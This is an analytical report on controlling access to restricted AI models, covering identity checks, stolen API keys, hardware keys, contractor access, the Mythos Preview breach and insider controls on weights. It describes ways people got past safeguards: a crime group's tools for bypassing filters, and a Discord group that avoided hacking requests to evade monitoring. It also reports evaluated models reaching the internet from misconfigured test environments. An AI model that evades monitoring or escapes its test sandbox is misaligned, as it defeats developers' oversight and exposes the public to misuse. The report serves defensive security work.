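Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are impostors. Suppose also that the developer's check stops 80% of impostors and wrongly refuses 3% of honest applicants. It would then refuse 80 impostors and admit 20, but it would also refuse 2,997 of the 99,900 honest applicants. Since nearly everyone it refuses is honest, a reviewer shouldn't take a failed check as proof of fraud.

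Now the developer adds a second check with the same error rates and requires everyone to pass both. The number of impostors who get in is:

100 × (share that the first check misses) × (share of those that the second check also misses)

Of 100 impostors, 20 pass the first check. If the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, the second check also passes 20% of those 20, so four get in. If whatever defeats the first check always defeats the second, all 20 get in, as they would with the first check alone.

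Most pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes. For example, if 15 of the 20 impostors who passed the first check used a willing stand-in, a second check that compared faces more strictly would stop none of those 15, because the stand-in's face matches the document. If it caught four of the other five, 16 impostors would get in.

The second check wrongly refuses some honest applicants whether or not it catches any impostors. If its mistakes are random among honest applicants, it refuses another 2,907 of them, bringing the total to 5,904. With the stricter face comparison, adding the second check would keep out four more impostors but almost double the number of wrongful refusals.

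Two checks are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different evidence. A document scan and a selfie both depend on the same person presenting the same card. Calling the employer's published number provides different evidence, as does reviewing how the account is used after approval. OpenAI's use of device signals alongside documents may help for the same reason.

A developer can also offer the second check as an appeal, only to people who failed the first. If the two checks fail independently, this cuts wrongful refusals from 2,997 to about 90, but it also lets in 16 more impostors, who fail the first check and pass the second.

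Anthropic concentrates its checks on suspicious accounts, which changes these numbers again. If its monitoring flags 1,000 of the 100,000 applicants, including 70 of the impostors, and only those 1,000 face the check, the check wrongly refuses just 28 honest people. But 14 of the flagged impostors pass, and the 30 impostors whom the monitoring missed are never checked.

| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Impostors admitted | Honest applicants refused |
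|---|---|---|
| One check for everyone | 20 | 2,997 |
| Both checks required, independent failures | 4 | 5,904 |
| Both checks required, second misses mostly the same impostors | 16 | 5,904 |
| Both checks required, second misses exactly the same impostors | 20 | 5,904 |
| Second check as an appeal, independent failures | 36 | 90 |
| One check, for flagged applicants only | 44 | 28 |

The example understates the developer's problem by treating the 80% as fixed. Impostors learn from each other, so once a seller finds a method that works, all of that seller's customers can use it and the rate drops.

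### When honest applicants fail

Many checks fail for ordinary reasons, such as a blurry photo or an expired document. Anthropic allows several attempts and says that most people succeed after retaking the photo or using a different ID. Retrying helps much less when the cause is a fixed feature of the applicant's documents, because the check will fail the same way each time.

A Taiwanese developer reported in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that an identity check had returned an "Identity Mismatch" because the developer's identity card was in Chinese and the OpenAI account was in English. The developer changed the account name to match an English-language passport, but the system didn't allow another attempt, and the support team's replies seemed automated. OpenAI states that nobody can manually override a result and that it can't give further details of a decision.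 Some applicants can retry or appeal, depending on the product.

Other people pass the identity check and still don't get access. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* comes from a user who had been in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme since April and needed to move to a new account because they were changing email address. The user passed Persona's check, but OpenAI replied that either it couldn't verify their identity or the account was ineligible. The cause may be OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person, which is meant to keep banned users out but would also block a user who is changing accounts.

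*Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that a paying Claude subscriber in New Zealand lost access immediately after submitting a Russian passport. Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the reason. Anthropic can also ban an account for breaking its rules, whatever the result of the identity check, so a user who receives no explanation can't tell which was the cause.

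### The privacy objection

Identity checks create a store of passport and face images that somebody might steal. A leaked face image is worse than a leaked password because people can't change their faces. DL News reported critics' complaints that companies offering KYC services have mishandled data and that their huge collections attract hackers.

Persona has had a security incident of its own, though its seriousness is unclear. The Next Web reported that roughly 2,500 files of Persona data were accessible on a US government-authorised server. Biometric Update described the exposed material as frontend code, the part of a website's software that runs in the visitor's browser. Exposing such code would be far less serious than leaking passports.

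Critics also worry about surveillance. Forrester listed "easier and more accurate user correlation and activity tracking" among the benefits Anthropic could expect, but many users dislike this tracking. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and divorces. Once they have verified their identity, the provider can connect those conversations to a legal name, and a court can order it to hand over both. Some users distrust Persona in particular because its investors include Founders Fund, the venture firm of Peter Thiel, who also co-founded the surveillance company Palantir. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied that Thiel has no role in the company's operations or decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

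Identity checks also raise the issue of consent. Anthropic's privacy policy for consumer accounts, in force since July 8, 2026, describes what the company collects from people who "choose" to verify. In PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the lawyer Tanya Chib pointed out that the policy doesn't explain what happens to people who decline. Chib argued that under European data protection law, consent is valid only if refusing carries no penalty. If a user must verify to keep a paid account, it is hard to call the choice free.

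Some applicants can't verify their identity because they lack the right documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both reject expired documents and temporary paper ones, so someone waiting for a replacement licence may be unable to verify for weeks, even though there's no doubt about who they are. OpenAI's list of accepted documents is slightly better for migrants because it explicitly includes residence permits and employment authorisation cards.

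The developers reply mainly with promises about the data. Anthropic encrypts it, doesn't train its models on it, and allows Persona to use it only for verification and fraud prevention. These limits reduce the ways the data could spread, but the amount a thief could take also depends on how long Persona keeps it. The State of AI reported that Anthropic had published no retention period for IDs, selfies or face templates. By contrast, the gaming platform Roblox, which also uses Persona, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing.

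Under Illinois law, a company that collects face geometry without proper consent faces penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook settled a case under that law for $650 million in 2021. Appeals help people whom the check has wrongly refused, but not those who don't want to hand over a passport, and reviewing an appeal may mean that more people see the passport.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

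A developer often wants to know something narrower than an applicant's full identity, such as whether a new account belongs to a real person who has no other account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a way for people to prove this anonymously.

A person first enrols with an issuer, which confirms that they are a real person and gives them a digital credential. When they later sign up for a service, their device proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing it. The device can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else. It can also prove that its owner hasn't yet used the credential with this service, or has used it fewer times than the service allows.

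This kind of credential would let a developer limit each person to one account without learning their name. Someone who lost their account for misuse couldn't open another with the same credential. The issuer may have seen a passport during enrolment, but the person wouldn't need to show it to each new service.

Personhood credentials would not replace a full KYC check. A developer can't compare an anonymous person with a sanctions list or ask their employer about them, and investigators would have no name to follow up after an attack. The credentials also don't stop applicants from using stand-ins. An Indonesian student who will verify a stranger's account for a dollar might lend a credential for the same price, although a strict limit of one account per service would let each recruit do this only once per service.

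Knowing that each account belongs to a different human may be enough for ordinary use of a public model, but a team that wants to run simulated attacks on a power grid should expect to give its name.

Similar products already exist. In April 2026, the month Anthropic's checks began, Persona launched Relay. According to Persona's *Relay Overview*, it confirms a single claim, such as that a user is over 18 or is a real human, and returns only the result. Persona then deletes the underlying data. The design separates the check from its later use, so no single party sees both who a person is and what they are doing online. Microsoft's *Vega* applies zero-knowledge proofs to official documents people carry on their phones, including mobile driving licences and the European Union's planned identity wallet.

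No frontier developer is known to use personhood credentials or anything like them to decide who can access its models. Persona supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company mentions Relay in its instructions for identity checks. Their current rules would also rule out a system like Vega, because neither accepts a mobile driving licence. Applicants have to photograph the physical card, even if their phone could prove the necessary facts without revealing their name.

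## Securing accounts and keys after approval

A developer approves a person or an organisation but attaches the approval to an account. A thief who takes over a vetted researcher's account gets the same reduced refusals without passing an identity check, and the thief's requests appear in the provider's logs as the researcher's. Biometric Update points out that OpenAI uses an identity check to link a real person to the account at approval, and a secure login to protect the account at each later sign-in.

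### Why a stolen key works

A stolen API key works for anyone who has it, from any computer, unless the customer or provider has added other restrictions.

Keys are also hard to hide, because a program must be able to read its key without anyone typing it in. Many programmers put the key in a configuration file or an environment variable, a setting that a hosting company stores and passes to the customer's program. Some accidentally publish it with their code. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for passwords and keys, counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% from 2024. Most of these probably don't give access to a frontier model. SC Media reports that secrets for supporting tools, such as the databases that supply documents to a model, were five times more likely to leak than those for core services like OpenAI's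 or Anthropic's.

Thieves also collect secrets with malware. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers, which criminals had released for free in August 2026 to advertise their paid collections. Okta, which sells login security, found only 24 working API keys for AI services. Session tokens, which browsers store to keep users logged in, were much more common. A thief who copies one may be able to use the account without logging in. The data included 561 tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 had not expired.

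### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that unauthorised users were generating illicit content on its Azure OpenAI service with its customers' API keys. They had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group, which it calls Storm-2139, divided the work. Some members wrote tools to bypass the service's safeguards, others adapted the tools and sold access, and their customers made sexual images of celebrities and other prohibited material. Stolen keys gave the group access it could resell, while the accounts stayed in the key owners' names. The group's interest extended beyond Microsoft, whose complaint also describes what appear to be stolen Google keys.

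Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and some participants in the group's channels published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft saw this reaction as a sign that its action was a powerful deterrent. The lawsuit may have deterred these people, but the wider trade in stolen access was thriving the following year.

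### The thefts of 2026

Security companies call the theft of access to AI models LLMjacking. In October and early November 2026, at least 15 platforms that host or build AI applications disclosed security incidents, according to a count by the security firm Wiz. Wiz found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to attribute all the attacks to one group, but the public reports showed that attackers repeatedly targeted customers' environment variables.

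The hosting company Railway had one of the costliest breaches. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the intruder searched Railway's database for variables whose names suggested AI keys. Railway estimated that the intruder might have decrypted variables from about 100,000 workspaces, which TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* describes as an upper limit. Railway suspects that buyers used the keys for distillation, but hasn't confirmed it.

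A customer who keeps several providers' keys in one place can lose them all at once. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that thieves broke into OpenCode Console, a tool that manages its users' credentials for AI providers, and left some users with bills of more than $1,000.

Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz followed two companies' keys after they were stolen from one of the affected platforms. Within 30 minutes, someone tested both keys with a single query each. The first key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. Heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, roughly 90% of which succeeded. The second key, which had some restrictions, surfaced after seven days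 in what looked like a resale operation. One network address used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. More than a million of them succeeded, so the restrictions didn't prevent large-scale use.

Reselling access makes the theft profitable. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises an investigation by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant that found victims with bills of up to $1 million. One underground service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe the service could make a profit only by using stolen keys.

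Most of these thieves seem to have wanted to use the models at someone else's expense. An account with reduced refusals would have additional value to criminals, so OpenAI asks its trusted users for more than a password.

### How a hardware security key works

A hardware security key is a small device that a user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When the user registers it with a website, it generates two linked numbers. The private number stays in the device, and the website stores the public one.

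At each login, the website sends a random challenge. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site the browser is connected to, and the user touches the device to approve. The device then signs the challenge with its private number, and the website checks the signature with the public number. A thief who records the signature cannot reuse it, because the next login will have a different challenge.

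Tying a hardware key's credential to a site's address protects against phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into handing over their login details. Someone who receives a login code by text message can be fooled into typing it into a convincing copy of OpenAI's site, and the thief can then enter it on the real one. A hardware key has no credential for the fake address, so it can't sign in there even if the user is fooled.

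Since October 1, 2026, every individual in OpenAI's trusted access programme has needed at least one such device. OpenAI requires that the private number be impossible to export and that the device provide attestation, a signed statement of its model, at registration. The attestation lets OpenAI reject software that imitates a hardware key and device models it doesn't accept, which currently include two made by TrustKey.

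Users need a second way to sign in, such as a passkey on their phone or in a password manager. Passkeys work like hardware keys and also resist phishing, but some are synchronised between a user's devices. An account with one hardware key and one synchronised passkey therefore still has a credential that a thief could copy. Registering two hardware keys avoids this.

Hardware keys also don't stop an account holder from cooperating with a buyer. A stand-in paid a few dollars to pass an identity check could then mail the buyer a hardware key.

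OpenAI applies the hardware-key rule only to individuals, who can't normally apply for its most powerful cybersecurity models. For organisations with Daybreak Red, the tier that includes those models, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires single sign-on, which means employees log in through their employer's system. The employer can require hardware keys, but if it accepts weaker logins, the most powerful models may be less well protected than the ones available to individuals.

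### Measured protection

The best-known measurements of how well different login challenges protect accounts come from a 2019 study of Google's users, which Google published with academic researchers. A code sent by text message stopped all attacks by automated bots, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. A prompt on the user's phone stopped 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 90% of targeted attacks. Google found no successful targeted phishing among people who used only security keys.

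Those people had chosen to use security keys, so they were probably more careful than average. Still, the result is what one would expect from the design, because a fake site can't get anything usable from a hardware key.

The study measured attacks on the login, but many recent thieves bypass it. Okta concludes that passkeys have made password theft harder but don't stop anyone from using a stolen session token or API key. In one case described by Help Net Security, a group set up a fake portal and persuaded visitors to paste in data containing an active access token. The visitors had already logged in properly, so the group didn't need their passwords or a second factor.

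Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token works, and OpenAI shortens them for accounts with its stricter security setting. Tying the token to one device, so that it doesn't work on any other, is a more complete solution. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, supports this, but each website must support it too, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage.

### Controls for automated use

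Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes a dilemma. Companies couldn't automate their work if someone had to touch a hardware key for every API request, but without that requirement, thieves could steal whatever credentials their programs used instead. OpenAI's instructions for API customers require a project's API key and, for GPT-6 Cyber, a permitted network address, but not a touch. Other controls therefore have to limit the damage if a thief gets the API key.

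A company can divide its account into projects with separate keys. It can then give its security team's project access to a sensitive model without giving the same access to its public chatbot. OpenAI tracks usage by key, which helps a company work out which key a thief is using.

Short-lived credentials expire automatically, often within an hour. In both of the thefts that Wiz followed, heavy use began days after the first test, when a one-hour credential would already have expired. But programs need some way to get new credentials, and thieves can steal that too. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a case from May 2026. The attacker had a long-term key that couldn't reach the AI models, used it to get temporary credentials with greater permissions, and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limits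 took effect.

Restricting a key to a list of permitted network addresses prevents a copy of it from working anywhere else. This works best for a company with its own fixed addresses. Customers of a hosting platform may share outgoing addresses with strangers, and if a shared address is permitted, anyone else who can send requests from it can use a copied key. Malware on one of the company's own servers can also send requests from a permitted address.

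Spending limits protect the victim's money and would have helped in most of the thefts of 2026, but they do little against someone who wants a few dangerous answers. At Anthropic's price for Mythos 5.2, a 5,000-token attack program would cost 20 cents. A thief who reaches the limit also cuts off the victim's own programs until somebody raises it.

Mutual TLS applies the principle of the hardware key to machines by using certificates on both sides. On an ordinary secure connection only the server proves its identity, but mutual TLS also requires the customer's program to prove that it holds a private number, without sending it. A leaked API key alone is therefore not enough to get in. If the private number is stored in a file beside the API key, a thief could take both at once, so a careful company keeps the number in a special chip. OpenAI's checklist for GPT-6 Cyber doesn't include client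 certificates.

### One GPT-6 Cyber request

Suppose a bank's security team has written a program that prompts GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in the bank's own payment server. OpenAI will answer only if the request meets all the conditions in this table.

| Condition | Theft it defeats | Theft it doesn't defeat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has approved the bank for Daybreak Red | A key stolen from an organisation without Red approval | A key stolen from an approved organisation |
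| OpenAI has separately approved the bank for GPT-6 Cyber and verified its security setup | A key stolen from an organisation that has only Red approval | A key stolen from an organisation that also has approval for the model |
| One of the bank's API organisation owners has enabled Red for a project other than the default one | A key stolen from a project without Red, such as the bank's public chatbot | A key stolen from the enabled project, or the takeover of an owner's account |
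| The request carries that project's key | The theft of any other project's key | The theft of this key |
| The request comes from a permitted address | A copied key used from the thief's own computer | Malware or a dishonest employee inside the bank's network |
| The request names GPT-6 Cyber and selects Daybreak Red | None | Any theft, because a thief can add the same settings |

The last condition prevents a programmer who selects Red while naming a different model from getting GPT-6 Cyber by mistake. Projects that store no data with OpenAI generally also need a feature called Private Safety Processing, and the bank must have budget left.

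Once a thief has the right project's key, the only remaining barriers are the address check and any budget limit. OpenAI requires the address check for this model by default. The check is probably the most important item on the list after approval, because keys leak often.

The project setting depends on the security of the accounts that can change it. Only API organisation owners can enable Red for a project, and being in charge of the project isn't enough. But a thief who takes over an owner's account could enable Red for another project and use that project's key. Similarly, in several of the cloud break-ins that Mandiant investigated, attackers used stolen access keys to turn on AI services that the victim had switched off.

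### Recovering an account

Every service needs a way to restore access for people who lose their login device, and thieves can try to use that process too. If a website resets accounts by email, anyone who controls the owner's email can get in without the hardware key. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, which introduces the setting that individual trusted users must turn on, gives this risk as the reason for disabling recovery by email and text message.

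Users who enrol save a set of recovery keys, each of which works once. After someone enters a valid key, OpenAI keeps the account locked for 48 hours before they can finish the recovery. The wait slows down a thief who has found a key, and the owner may notice in time. An owner who suspects a theft can replace the keys, which invalidates the old set, but OpenAI doesn't say in its instructions whether this cancels a recovery already under way.

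OpenAI's support staff can explain the recovery options, but they can't reset the password, turn off the setting or add a new way to sign in. This prevents an impostor from talking them into handing over the account, but it also means that a real owner who loses every login method and all their recovery keys may lose the account permanently. For an ordinary account with a second login factor, support can verify the user over a few days and then email a one-time login, although it will do this only once. For its trusted users, OpenAI has accepted a higher risk of locking out real owners to reduce the risk of letting in impostors.

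The 48-hour wait could also be a serious problem for someone who loses a hardware key while responding to a cyberattack. A second registered key avoids the wait if it is kept separately from the first.

A thief who gets into the account might try to turn off the stricter setting, which would bring back passwords and email recovery. OpenAI may ask for a secure login first, and the account can lose its trusted access if the setting is turned off. To regain it, the owner must fix the settings, verify their identity again and go through another review, with no guarantee of approval. Removing trusted access makes the stolen account less useful to the thief, but the owner can also lose access through no fault of their own.

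Deleting a stolen API key and creating another may not shut out the thief. According to Menow's *Railway : vos clés AWS et Google Cloud nécessitent aussi des vérifications*, short-lived tokens obtained with a Google Cloud key can keep working for up to an hour after the owner disables it. The thief may also have used the key to create other ways in, which the owner has to find and remove. Mandiant found that some attackers had made extra accounts for themselves, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills.

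## Controlling access by contractors, partners and staff

When a developer approves a bank for a restricted model, it checks the bank and the person who applied on the bank's behalf. The bank then decides which employees can use the model, and it may also give access to temporary workers or outside consultants the developer doesn't know about. The approval therefore covers everyone the bank admits, including people it hires later.

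Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He thought this made a leak nearly inevitable (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

A made-up example shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak is then:

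1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^(number of people)

If a developer approves 50 organisations and each lets in 100 people, the chance is about 63%. If each lets in only ten, it falls to about 10%. Anthropic now sets limits of 75 and 25 users for its two higher cybersecurity tiers, which reduces this risk in a way that careful vetting of the organisations can't.

### Why suppliers get access first

Developers rely on outside companies to help build and test their models. Some write training examples or rate a model's answers. Others look for dangerous abilities or build simulated computer networks for testing a model's hacking skills. Much of this work has to happen before release, because a worrying test result is far less useful once the public has the model. A supplier's employees may therefore be using a model weeks before the first customer does.

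Suppliers may also face fewer safeguards than customers. A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a network learns little if a filter blocks every attempt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company deliberately switched off its cyber safeguards for some evaluations. In three of them, Claude models got into real computer systems because a supplier had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the company's search of its records identified four evaluations in which models had reached the internet. The same supplier had built all four environments, so Anthropic was repeatedly exposed to that supplier's mistakes.

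Sometimes a developer doesn't realise how much its contractors can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case, which came to light in 2026. This is probably the same failure as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, unnoticed at the time, that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions. If so, Anthropic accidentally gave contractors a less restricted service than the public for most of a year.

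### The Mythos Preview breach

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people who had not applied to Anthropic for access started using the model. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members gather information about unreleased AI models.

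One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group worked out where to find the model by combining this person's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI. The trade site VKTR, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the group tried several strategies before one worked. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromised open-source tool Mercor used. A weakness in one supplier's software helped outsiders reach a restricted model through another supplier. Anthropic's vetting of the Glasswing partners didn't stop the group, because it didn't come in through a partner.

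The group reportedly asked the model for simple things, such as websites, and avoided anything to do with hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. This misuse would have been hard to detect by monitoring for dangerous requests alone. The access became public when someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, which also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. There is no public sign that Anthropic had found the group first.

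Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that the group had used the model regularly since getting in, a period of at least two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on April 23 that the group still had access, but attributed this to Bloomberg, so it isn't separate evidence that access continued after April 21. Anthropic's statement to the press didn't mention cutting the group off, and no published account gives an end date.

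Several accounts disagree on other dates, mostly for harmless reasons. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*, a Reuters story from Bengaluru, dates Bloomberg's article to April 22. Bloomberg published it at 9:41 p.m. UTC on April 21, when it was already April 22 in India. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* says that Anthropic confirmed its investigation on April 22, whereas Tech Brew (2026) quotes the company as telling Bloomberg about it.

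Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, puts both the model's debut and the group's access in February. This difference would matter more, because outsiders would have had the model for weeks before any Glasswing partner, but it is probably a mistake. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that its staff began using an early version on February 24, which may have caused the confusion. Tech Brew reports that the group itself gave Bloomberg the date of April 7.

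Anthropic confirmed little more than that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity had spread to its own systems. CBS News adds that Anthropic uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models. The claims about the contractor's role, the date of entry and the harmless use come from Bloomberg's source and the material that Bloomberg saw. A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day, but not of when the access began or what the group did at other times. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but nothing else in the public accounts supports this. Tom's Hardware reports that the worker shared the model with colleagues, while other outlets describe the users as members of an online forum.

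Nobody has linked the group to a cyberattack. Lindner concluded that China must already have breached the model if "some random Discord online forum" could reach it, but the evidence does not establish that. The group had a member inside a supplier, and a foreign intelligence service would first have to recruit or impersonate such a person. Such a service would, however, have far more money and patience than a few hobbyists, and would be less likely to talk to a journalist.

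### What would have stopped it or exposed it

If Bloomberg's source was right about how the group got in, several failures contributed. The table matches each one to measures that a developer and its suppliers could take.

| Failure | Measure that could have stopped it | Measure that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's employee could reach a model that the job may not have required | The least access that the job needs | A log of which worker uses which model, compared with assigned work |
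| Other people could use that employee's access | Individual accounts tied to approved devices | An alert when one account is active in several places |
| Finding the model's location was a large part of getting in | A separate permission check for each model | An alert when an account first tries a restricted model |
| A breach at another supplier revealed where to look | Less sensitive information in suppliers' hands | A contractual duty to report breaches quickly |
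| Access continued for at least two weeks | Expiry by default | Regular review of the supplier's accounts and logs |

Giving people the least access they need is easiest when the job is narrow. Someone who rates answers for politeness can see the answers in a tool that the developer controls, without being able to send the model any requests. An evaluator who looks for dangerous abilities needs to choose their own requests, so the developer has to limit something else, such as the number of evaluators or the length of the project. Tight limits can weaken the tests. RUSI, the think tank that has called for outside testers to have more access, would see that as a serious drawback.

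Expiry by default means that access ends on a set date unless someone renews it. If a developer gives an evaluator 14 days to finish a test and then forgets about the account, the evaluator is locked out after 14 days, instead of keeping an open account that nobody is watching. This measure would have helped in the Mythos case only if the contractor's assignment had ended or was about to, which is unclear from Bloomberg's report.

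Developers may also be slow to learn that a supplier's employee has left. A contract can require the supplier to report every departure the same day. Single sign-on through the supplier's own system is more reliable, because closing someone's account there also ends their access to the model. Prompt removal protects against the ordinary problem of former contractors whose passwords still work. It wouldn't have stopped the group in the Mythos case, because the worker involved was still employed, according to The Next Web.

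If a supplier's whole team shares one login, the developer can't identify or remove one person, just as it can't identify or remove one customer when an aggregator uses a single key for all of them. Individual accounts make this possible, and requiring an approved device makes an account harder to lend. An employee can still type in a friend's questions, but that takes far more effort than sharing a password, and every request can be traced to the employee.

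Knowing a model's name or location shouldn't be enough to gain access to it. A developer should assume that outsiders will learn or guess its models' names, and should authorise each account separately for each model. A contractor with access to last year's public model would then get an error message from the new one, even after guessing its name correctly. Ram Varadarajan, the chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture, and policies fail." That is true of a contract clause that forbids sharing, but a server that checks every request is the kind of architecture he wants.

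All these measures are harder to enforce on somebody else's computers. The Next Web attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the supplier's controls. Audit rights narrow the gap by letting the developer inspect the supplier's account lists, logs and subcontractors. But an annual audit could easily miss a two-week breach, so it is better for the supplier to send its logs to the developer continuously. The developer could also require suppliers to work inside its own environment. That would give it full control over their accounts, but it would also bring more outsiders into its network.

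Software suppliers pose a similar problem, even when none of their staff have access. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how AI agents reportedly reached the company's business systems through third-party software. A developer that asks its contractors for a list of employees should probably also ask which outside programs can read its data.

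### The developer's own staff

A developer's employees usually get a new model before anyone else, when the developer knows least about what it can do. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before launch, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy internal use for coding, producing data and other work.

Employees can misuse a model or steal its weights. An employee who uses an unreleased model to attack someone leaves a record of the requests on the developer's servers, and the developer can close the account. The developer can't monitor or switch off a stolen copy of the weights, so it has good reason to put its strictest controls on access to the weights.

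At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights or certain other sensitive resources. This stops an employee acting alone or a thief who has taken over one employee's account. It works only if the second person considers the request. An engineer who gets 40 approval requests a day will soon approve them all without reading them, so it helps to keep requests rare and to make each applicant give a reason and an end date. Two employees who conspire can defeat the rule, but one has to risk asking the other.

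Other controls limit what a thief could do with a stolen login. Employees with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour. Only devices that Anthropic manages can connect to the systems that hold the weights, and those systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. The company separates its more sensitive systems from the rest, so that breaking into one doesn't open the others. It also collects logs centrally and uses software to check them for unusual activity.

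Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the weights run to several terabytes. If a limit allowed 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 56 hours to copy two terabytes. That leaves time to detect the theft if someone is monitoring outgoing data.

For everyday coding, where requiring a second approval for each use would be impractical, logging sessions is a more realistic control, especially if the reviewers don't work for the same manager as the engineers they review. A developer can apply stricter controls to a version with its safeguards turned off by keeping it in a separate environment, admitting only the people who test it, and requiring a second approval for each new tester. Sometimes the law also requires a developer to exclude certain employees, as in June 2026, when the US order on foreign nationals' use of Mythos 5 covered Anthropic's own staff.

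AI agents complicate these arrangements, because employees increasingly work through them. Anthropic doesn't let Mythos Preview manage access controls, but says it occasionally gives the model relatively sensitive internal access, which increases the risk of exposing data. An employee who can't open a confidential file might be able to get its contents from an agent that can. The simplest remedy is to give an agent no more access than the person it is working for, though this makes the agent less useful for jobs that involve several teams.

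Anthropic says these controls are meant to protect the weights against most attackers who don't work for a state and against "unsophisticated insiders". It considers insiders sophisticated if they have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The programme therefore doesn't promise protection against the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic also reported errors in its security processes during the development of Mythos Preview. It didn't consider them a significant safety risk at the time, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

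### From RAND's levels to developers' frameworks

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gave developers a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of the most capable hacking organisations, such as those run by leading states, and level 5 is meant to withstand their top-priority operations. RAND's advice included keeping the weights on fewer systems and giving fewer people access to them.

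Anthropic's stated aims in April 2026 come closest to level 3, but don't cover the more dangerous insiders. RAND's scale is also a poor guide to breaches like the one in April, because it measures how well a developer protects the model's weights, which the Discord group apparently never accessed. A developer could protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service and still fail to stop a contractor's friends from using the model.

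Developers now describe their precautions mainly in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and limiting severe risks. Twelve companies published such frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The frameworks typically specify which dangerous abilities a company will test for, what precautions it will take if a model has them, and who makes the decisions. These precautions include information security measures against model theft, and rules on staff access belong among those measures.

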